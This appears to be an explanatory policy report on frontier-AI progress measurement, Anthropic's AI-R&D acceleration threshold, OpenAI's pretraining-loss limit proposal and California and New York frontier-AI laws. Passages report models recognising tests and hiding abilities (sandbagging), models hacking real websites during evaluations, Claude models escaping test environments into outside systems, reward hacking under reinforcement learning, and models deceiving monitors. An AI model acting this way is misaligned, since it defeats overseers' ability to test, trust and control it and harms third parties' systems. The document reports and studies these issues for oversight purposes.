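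It had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes values above and below two, so we can't tell from the benchmarks whether the pace had doubled. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for that lower figure is that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

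METR's rough guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model may get better at those much faster than at choosing which research is worth doing.

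Anthropic's figures were also very close to the threshold. Its public August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied 1.97. A measurement this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a policy that depends on the difference leaves the decision to whoever interprets the data.

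#### Two documents, one day apart

When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it had to describe the risks of its business in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it amended the prospectus to add that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

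The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026), which examined an early version in September, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but found the model a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to check.

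Both documents can be right because the system card assessed one finished model, while the prospectus assessed how fast Anthropic expects to produce better ones. Suppose Mythos 5.2 helps staff build its successor in half the usual time. The acceleration would already be under way, but it would show up in benchmark scores only once the successor exists. The policy allows for this by counting progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

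The second part of the threshold is unusual for a capability-based rule because it tests a rate of progress, which depends on every model the company uses, its staff and its chips. This makes the test closer to a measure of the company than of its product. A smaller firm could use Mythos 5.2 for its own research and never come near the threshold.

Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic was wrong to say that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold, because METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as three. The policy's wording gives Anthropic only a weak defence, that the estimate was slightly below two. The estimate could as easily be too low as too high, and a day later Anthropic itself abandoned this defence for the company as a whole.

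Outsiders can't check the new finding because it depends on forecasts, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR saw some forecasts, but Anthropic didn't allow it to describe them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers move faster.

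It is also unclear what the finding obliges Anthropic to do. For models at this threshold, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, use AI to search those records for problems, and systematically test whether Claude pursues the goals it should. It doesn't plan an automatic pause. The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Since the November finding concerned future models, Anthropic could argue that none of its present models triggers this duty. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

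FutureSearch reports that Google's latest assessment, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, lists both of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research as not reached. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently, so comparing their assessments wouldn't show which company's research AI has accelerated more.

### What testing before release can miss

Testers may not discover everything a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability because too few of the tasks were hard enough. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from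 Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A criminal group can spend months on the same model and needs to succeed only once. In the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so their results may understate what it could do with better tools.

Anthropic's main reply is that its testers should match the effort it expects from attackers, its stated aim since 2024. The precautionary rule also helps, because testers who know that their methods are weak can treat a high score as the minimum of what the model can do and add safeguards before it reaches the threshold. But a developer can do this only if it has some idea how much its testers are missing.

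#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. It could follow rules it would otherwise break, or deliberately do badly on a task to hide an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic argues that models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermines its tests of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz replies that recognising a test changes little for a model with nothing to hide but lets a model with something to hide conceal it, so the results are least reliable for the models that matter most.

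Developers can partly address this problem by studying a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, and by watching how staff use the model in ordinary work before release. Mowshowitz considers such trial use valuable if the company monitors it properly. A model is less likely to mistake ordinary work for a test, but this work rarely includes an opportunity to build a weapon, so developers learn more about its habits than about its most dangerous abilities.

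#### Companies judging themselves

The people who decide whether an Anthropic model has crossed a threshold also run the company, which earns money by releasing models. The thresholds leave them plenty of discretion, because "significantly help" isn't quantified and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

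Outside reviewers have made some difference. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not "adequately" support the company's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic proposed. Anthropic's policy also requires it to show the full version of each risk report to at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously, and forbids contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

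These are real checks, but Anthropic controls most of the conditions. METR worked without payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could edit its summaries of the Mythos tests before METR approved the final text. The company's trust, a body set up to oversee it, can demand an outside review of a risk report but hadn't done so for August's, according to Mowshowitz. None of the reviewers can stop a release. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and for governments to apply that arrangement to every relevant company.

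#### Tools and settings that nobody tested

The objection in Fortune that nobody can foresee every tool and setting is a strong argument against treating a pass as permanent. A model that can't plan an experiment alone may be able to next year with a better search tool, a database of laboratory methods and three other agents checking its work. Its weights would be the same, so the developer might have no new release to prompt another test.

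Developers sometimes don't know which tools a model has, even while they are testing it. Mowshowitz points out that in one set of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when problems at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

The developers' best reply is that they don't rely on tests alone. They can filter requests, watch for misuse and revise their assessment after release. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering the models already in use. Its biological safeguards also apply to whatever a customer connects to the model. A filter on questions about dangerous viruses can work even if nobody predicted the tool that would make the answer useful.

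That reply depends on the safeguards working, which also has to be tested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological requests, which the company disclosed in August after failing to notice it for eleven months. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the past risk. It had correctly identified the dangerous ability and chosen a suitable safeguard, but no one had checked the safeguard closely enough to see that part of it was missing.

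## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by pretraining loss

Safety frameworks test for dangers that somebody has already imagined. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would track each new model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, and would agree not to go past a set level until they can understand and monitor models better.

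*OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm among AI researchers that week. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Two days before Pachocki's post, news broke that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

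### How to calculate the loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers teach the resulting base model to follow instructions and solve problems, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Pretraining loss describes only the base model, so it doesn't capture the effects of post-training.

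Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

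Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

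Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A computer can store text in fewer bits if it can predict what comes next, because it needs to record only what the prediction got wrong. Predicting text well takes many different abilities. For example, if a line of code checks that a function returns a certain number, a model that can work out the number will predict that line better than one that can't.

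Loss is an unusually pure measure of capability. Unlike Anthropic's biological thresholds, it involves only a model and a text, with no hypothetical user or weapon. Testers also don't need to elicit a good performance, because they directly read the probabilities the model assigns to the text.

Researchers have observed that lower loss tends to go with greater useful ability, but there are exceptions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 45% and a wrong token 50%. Its top guess is never right, yet its loss is 0.80. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 90% half the time and 10% the other half. Its top guess is right half the time, but its loss is 1.20 because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss.

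### The limit Pachocki proposed

Pachocki called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". A developer that reached the first limit would go no further until the industry had achieved a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The industry would then agree on the next limit. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the safety arguments for them.

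The proposal uses pretraining loss as a measure of capability and would require developers to stop at a set limit, whereas crossing a threshold in a safety framework usually leads to more safeguards. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, so they could halt a run before the model crossed the limit. Most tests of dangerous abilities have to wait until the model can follow instructions.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support the idea. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and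 current methods of checking their alignment to work less well.

A model in that range gives the correct token a probability of about 50% on (geometric) average, up from 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. The range has no special meaning in theory.

### Thirteen models and one bend in the line

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. In the fitted lines, loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

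OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months at the newer rate, or in around three years at the older rate. The average decline from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 is roughly 0.05 a year, and at that rate OpenAI would reach 0.70 in a little over a year.

The steeper line warrants caution because it covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models. Cotra and colleagues left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit, and they discuss what additional data would help interpret the change. On December 5, METR researchers tried to explain why the trends in two composite measures of capability hadn't changed when the trend in loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If so, a better base model doesn't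 always benefit as much from longer reasoning. METR described the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw argues, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research at once. That fits the flat stretch before the bend. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and the average rate may be a better guide to future progress.

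Mowshowitz also reports two doubts about the measurements. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for that.

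### Comparing companies that count tokens differently

The tokenizer affects the result because the formula averages over tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. The table uses invented numbers to compare two models on the same 1,000 characters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 350 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Total loss | 175 | 192.5 |
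| Loss per character | 0.175 | 0.1925 |
| Bits needed to store the passage | 252 | 278 |

Model B has a much lower loss per token, but it predicts the passage worse. Its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict, but it has to predict 100 more of them. If the industry set its limit at a loss of 0.60 per token, the developer of Model B would have to stop, while the developer of the stronger Model A could continue.

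On the day Pachocki's post appeared, David Manheim raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right that the adjustment is easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves the problem. But Manheim also thinks a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

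Choosing the text to test on is a harder problem. Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, because each company tests on its own code. The slopes should be compared as percentages, because a fall of 0.1 per token would take 25 off Model A's total loss and 35 off Model B's.

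A shared test text would allow a direct comparison. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could make such a comparison fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a company that trained on it would spoil the measurement. It would also have to choose the kind of text. A company that put more code into its training data would probably do better on code, even if its model had improved at little else.

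### Improvements that leave the loss unchanged

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage gives the figures he used, which pair each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index.

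| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki's post also acknowledges this gap between loss and scores. Reasoning in writing before answering can make a model far better at mathematics, but it doesn't reduce the model's perplexity.

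A limit on loss could therefore change how companies improve their models without stopping them. Kaplan warns that it would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to get the reward in ways its developer didn't intend. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also raised the problem that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

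Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives evidence on how much progress would continue under a limit. It studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models were gaining ten points a year, models held at a fixed loss would still gain about five. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code or on web text.

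Ivanov isn't sure this would hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move researchers and chips to post-training.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised this objection in January 2025, warning that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce the most capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning. OpenAI's 2026 figures suggest that pretraining matters again, so a limit on it would restrict more than it would have in 2025. Better algorithms also lower the loss but don't show up in a count of operations, which gives loss one clear advantage over training compute.

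### A reason to look worse

Under a limit on loss, a company that cheats would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas on most benchmarks it would want a higher score. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model could still write software and plan experiments with hardly any trouble.

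An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A company could also legitimately train its model to predict several tokens at once, for good technical reasons, and an auditor would then have to decide whether its loss was still comparable. Kaplan similarly says that developers can change the loss by altering how they set up training or format the test.

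Manheim agrees that sabotaging a score on a known text would be easy, but he thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives. That seems right for a company acting in good faith, since measuring loss doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model "significantly helps" a novice.

A limit also wouldn't stop companies from developing methods they don't yet use. If OpenAI kept finding improvements at its 2026 rate through a year-long pause, it might cut its loss by as much as 0.16 soon after the limit was lifted. Another company or government could also steal the unused methods and apply them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as the largest training runs, though research ideas are much harder to measure than a finished model's loss.

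They still support the proposal, arguing that even a temporary limit would provide more time and that the industry could correct the standard as people found ways around it. They think other measures would slow AI more effectively, and they want an independent party to decide whether a company has complied, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for. Manheim would go further and stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

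### No danger marked on the scale

Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki lists the gap between loss and practical tests as a weakness of his proposal. A biologist can argue about whether a model with a given virology score would help someone grow a virus, but a loss of 0.69 doesn't show what a model can do in virology, hacking or AI research. A small model trained mainly on hacking could do serious damage without coming near the limit, and a large model could cross it while being good mainly at literature.

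Another weakness he lists is that the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is unknown. Loss can't fall to zero because some text, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, is unpredictable however capable the model is. A model with a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's test set has nearly exhausted what it could learn from predicting that text if the floor is 0.65, but still has much to learn if the floor is 0.30.

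How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. Larsen and colleagues want AI development to slow down now, because they think alignment research, security and society are unprepared, and a limit can serve that purpose even if nobody knows what happens at a loss of 0.69. Someone who wants development to continue until a particular danger appears would need to know, and would learn more from capability tests.

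### Loss compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike pretraining loss, a composite of benchmark scores includes the gains from later training. Epoch AI fixes the scale of its composite index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.2 about 152, although the two models have similar pretraining losses.

The two measures also show the acceleration starting in different years. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began building reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026. Because every company's models take the same tests, outsiders can compare companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did so in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On that reading, Anthropic's recent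 acceleration may be the same change happening later, rather than the result of AI speeding up research.

However, a composite index's results depend on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI also built an index from a single benchmark, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and found no acceleration. Companies can also train for well-known benchmarks, and someone has to keep writing harder ones as models improve. A rise from 130 to 140 on the index also needn't be as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150.

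Mowshowitz wants every developer to publish its loss figures, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company. On November 30 he criticised Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan replied with a proposal to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, had already suggested tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Most of these are facts about the company that a tester can't find by examining the model.

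### What a common limit would compare

A common limit would let companies compare how well each base model predicts the same text, provided that the text was kept secret, loss was measured per character, and an auditor could run the models. The comparison wouldn't depend on how many chips a company used or how efficient its algorithms were. It would also work for unreleased models.

The auditor would still not know how much the model had gained from reinforcement learning, which tools it could use, or what a team of its copies could do together. A limit on loss also applies regardless of who uses the model or for what. Deciding when to lift the limit would require a separate measure. A company could build a successor to chain-of-thought monitors and declare the milestone reached, but the other companies would need to agree on how often the new monitor must catch a model that is trying to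 deceive it.

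## Laws and pledges that cover large developers

Pachocki's limit would bind only the companies that agreed to it. A legislature can impose duties without their agreement, but it must first decide which companies to cover. California's legislature tried in 2024 with Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which covered developers based on the size of their models. The bill would have required them to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down promptly and to undergo yearly outside audits (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

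### SB 1047's two triggers

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the bill's criteria for covering a model changed in the legislature. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as a model trained with that much computation did in 2024, which would have included efficient models that needed less.

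After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the May version's performance test, which was meant to cover strong models that were cheap to train. They added a cost floor to exclude cheap models that were no longer near the frontier. To be covered, a model now had to use both more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing at market prices.

The cost floor would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a run slightly above the compute threshold costs $140 million and the bill would have covered the model, but at $1.40 an hour the same run costs $98 million and the model would have been exempt.

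Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to how it determined which models were covered rather than to the duties it imposed. He said it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used their recommendations to turn another bill, SB 53, into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the change. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

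SB 53 classifies developers by the compute used to train their models and by company revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

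New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The bill originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version uses the same two tests as California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
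|---|---|---|
| Model test | More than 10^26 FLOP | The same |
| Company test | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
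| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

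In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses notes that California's laws are among its targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by mid-November 2026 no federal action had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though Congress still could. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would override state laws only on the safety functions it covers, so states could still regulate matters such as child safety.

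### Which companies are covered and what they have reported

Neither law lists the companies it covers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI almost certainly meet both tests, and all five publish safety frameworks. Anthropic also published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Anyone can look up a publicly traded company's revenue, but outsiders usually have to estimate its training compute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, still counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works.

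Companies report incidents confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the public can't yet count them. The office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

Even then, the summaries may leave out some of the most worrying events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control that falls short of catastrophe is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a company must report a model's behaviour only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and did so in a way that materially raised the risk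 of catastrophe. A model that hacks a real website by mistake during a test might meet none of these conditions.

Employees may also know about incidents that a company hasn't reported. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. SB 53's new protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem by chance might not qualify. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakening more generally to lobbying by the technology industry.

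### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan would count spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer that lawmakers not use training compute at all. Around the time of Newsom's veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which did better by reasoning at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 on such tasks. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together on one job, and the combined system may be dangerous even if no single model crosses a compute threshold.

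Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer's final training run takes 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Some of the training text is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters would need this many to write 10 trillion tokens:

*2 × 500 billion × 10 trillion = 10^25 operations*

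The developer is covered only if the law counts those operations, which bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. A run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy raises the same problem, because the developer has done some of the work twice. And if a model keeps learning after release, the law could count all the computation used to answer customers' questions. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will settle these issues differently, so that one state covers a model and another doesn't.

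A fixed threshold also goes out of date, as the EU's is doing. A regulator with few technical staff then has less time for dangerous models because it also has to review ordinary ones. Raising the threshold would exclude some ordinary models but still wouldn't catch small models like o3-mini.

Using direct tests for dangerous abilities to decide which companies the law covers would avoid these problems but create a worse one, because companies would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public currently relies on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

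They would instead cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. The figure is only an illustration. Counting planned spending means the law can apply before a company has finished its first large model. They compare AI companies with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a mistake anywhere in a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

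Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The law could require regular reports on whatever the company is training, storing or using. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

### Three invented developers

The table applies both tests to three invented developers. Alder sells a leading chatbot. Birch is a start-up that rented enough chips for one large training run, but its model turned out mediocre. Cedar has spent heavily on reinforcement learning, and its fairly small models are among the best at finding security flaws.

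| Developer | Largest training run, all stages | AI research spending a year | Revenue a year | Compute test (over 10^26 FLOP) | Spending test (over $1 billion) | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | $8 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $400 million | $60 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cedar | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $2 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

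The compute test covers Birch's mediocre model but not Cedar's dangerous ones. If a law applies only to developers that meet both tests, it covers only Alder. Applying it to developers that meet either test would cover all three, but Birch would then have to report on a model that nobody is worried about.

Under SB 53, Alder has the full set of duties and Birch has a shorter set. Cedar has none, although its revenue is six times the law's threshold. A revenue threshold can also miss a company that spends a lot before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. A spending test would be more likely to catch such a company.

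The example favors the spending test because Cedar's models are the dangerous ones. The test would do worse if Birch's model were good at designing viruses.

### Objections to a spending test

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a small company may one day build a dangerous model. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, governments might consider strict limits on who may own or use powerful models, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They also favor heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate smaller developers. They still think a law for the largest companies would be necessary, because the most advanced models would bring risks of their own.

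The opposite mistake is to cover a large company with no dangerous model. Suppose a phone maker spends $1.5 billion a year on a general-purpose model that is worse than ones anyone can download. If reporting on its safety costs $2 million, about 0.13% of the research budget, the company loses little and the regulator learns that there is little to worry about. If the law required a licence for each training run, the mistake would cost both sides much more. A spending test alone is therefore easier to defend for transparency duties than for licences, which should probably also depend on what a company's models can do.

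A company might also split itself into several businesses that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields. Banking law, for instance, looks at whether companies are under common control. So few companies can afford frontier AI that a split would be obvious. A developer could more easily dispute what counts as research. If it spent $1.2 billion, it could classify $300 million of engineers' pay as product maintenance, and an auditor would have to work out what those engineers did.

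Efficient newcomers are a harder problem for a spending threshold. Anthropic's policy uses the example of algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three. A newcomer could then reach a dangerous level of ability while spending far less than the threshold, much as DeepSeek's V3 came close to leading models but stayed under the EU's compute threshold.

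Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need fewer updates than a model-based one, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. That is probably true of the leaders, who will keep spending billions to stay ahead. But a spending test covers the companies at the frontier, and companies that spend less can later build models as dangerous as the ones that were once at the frontier. Lowering the spending threshold every year would cover more of these followers, but it would gradually undo the test's main advantage of exempting small companies.

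They also suggest a compromise in which a company that trains one large model takes on duties covering all its risky activities. SB 53 does roughly this, but its heavier duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred promises to laws. On September 29, 2026, the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

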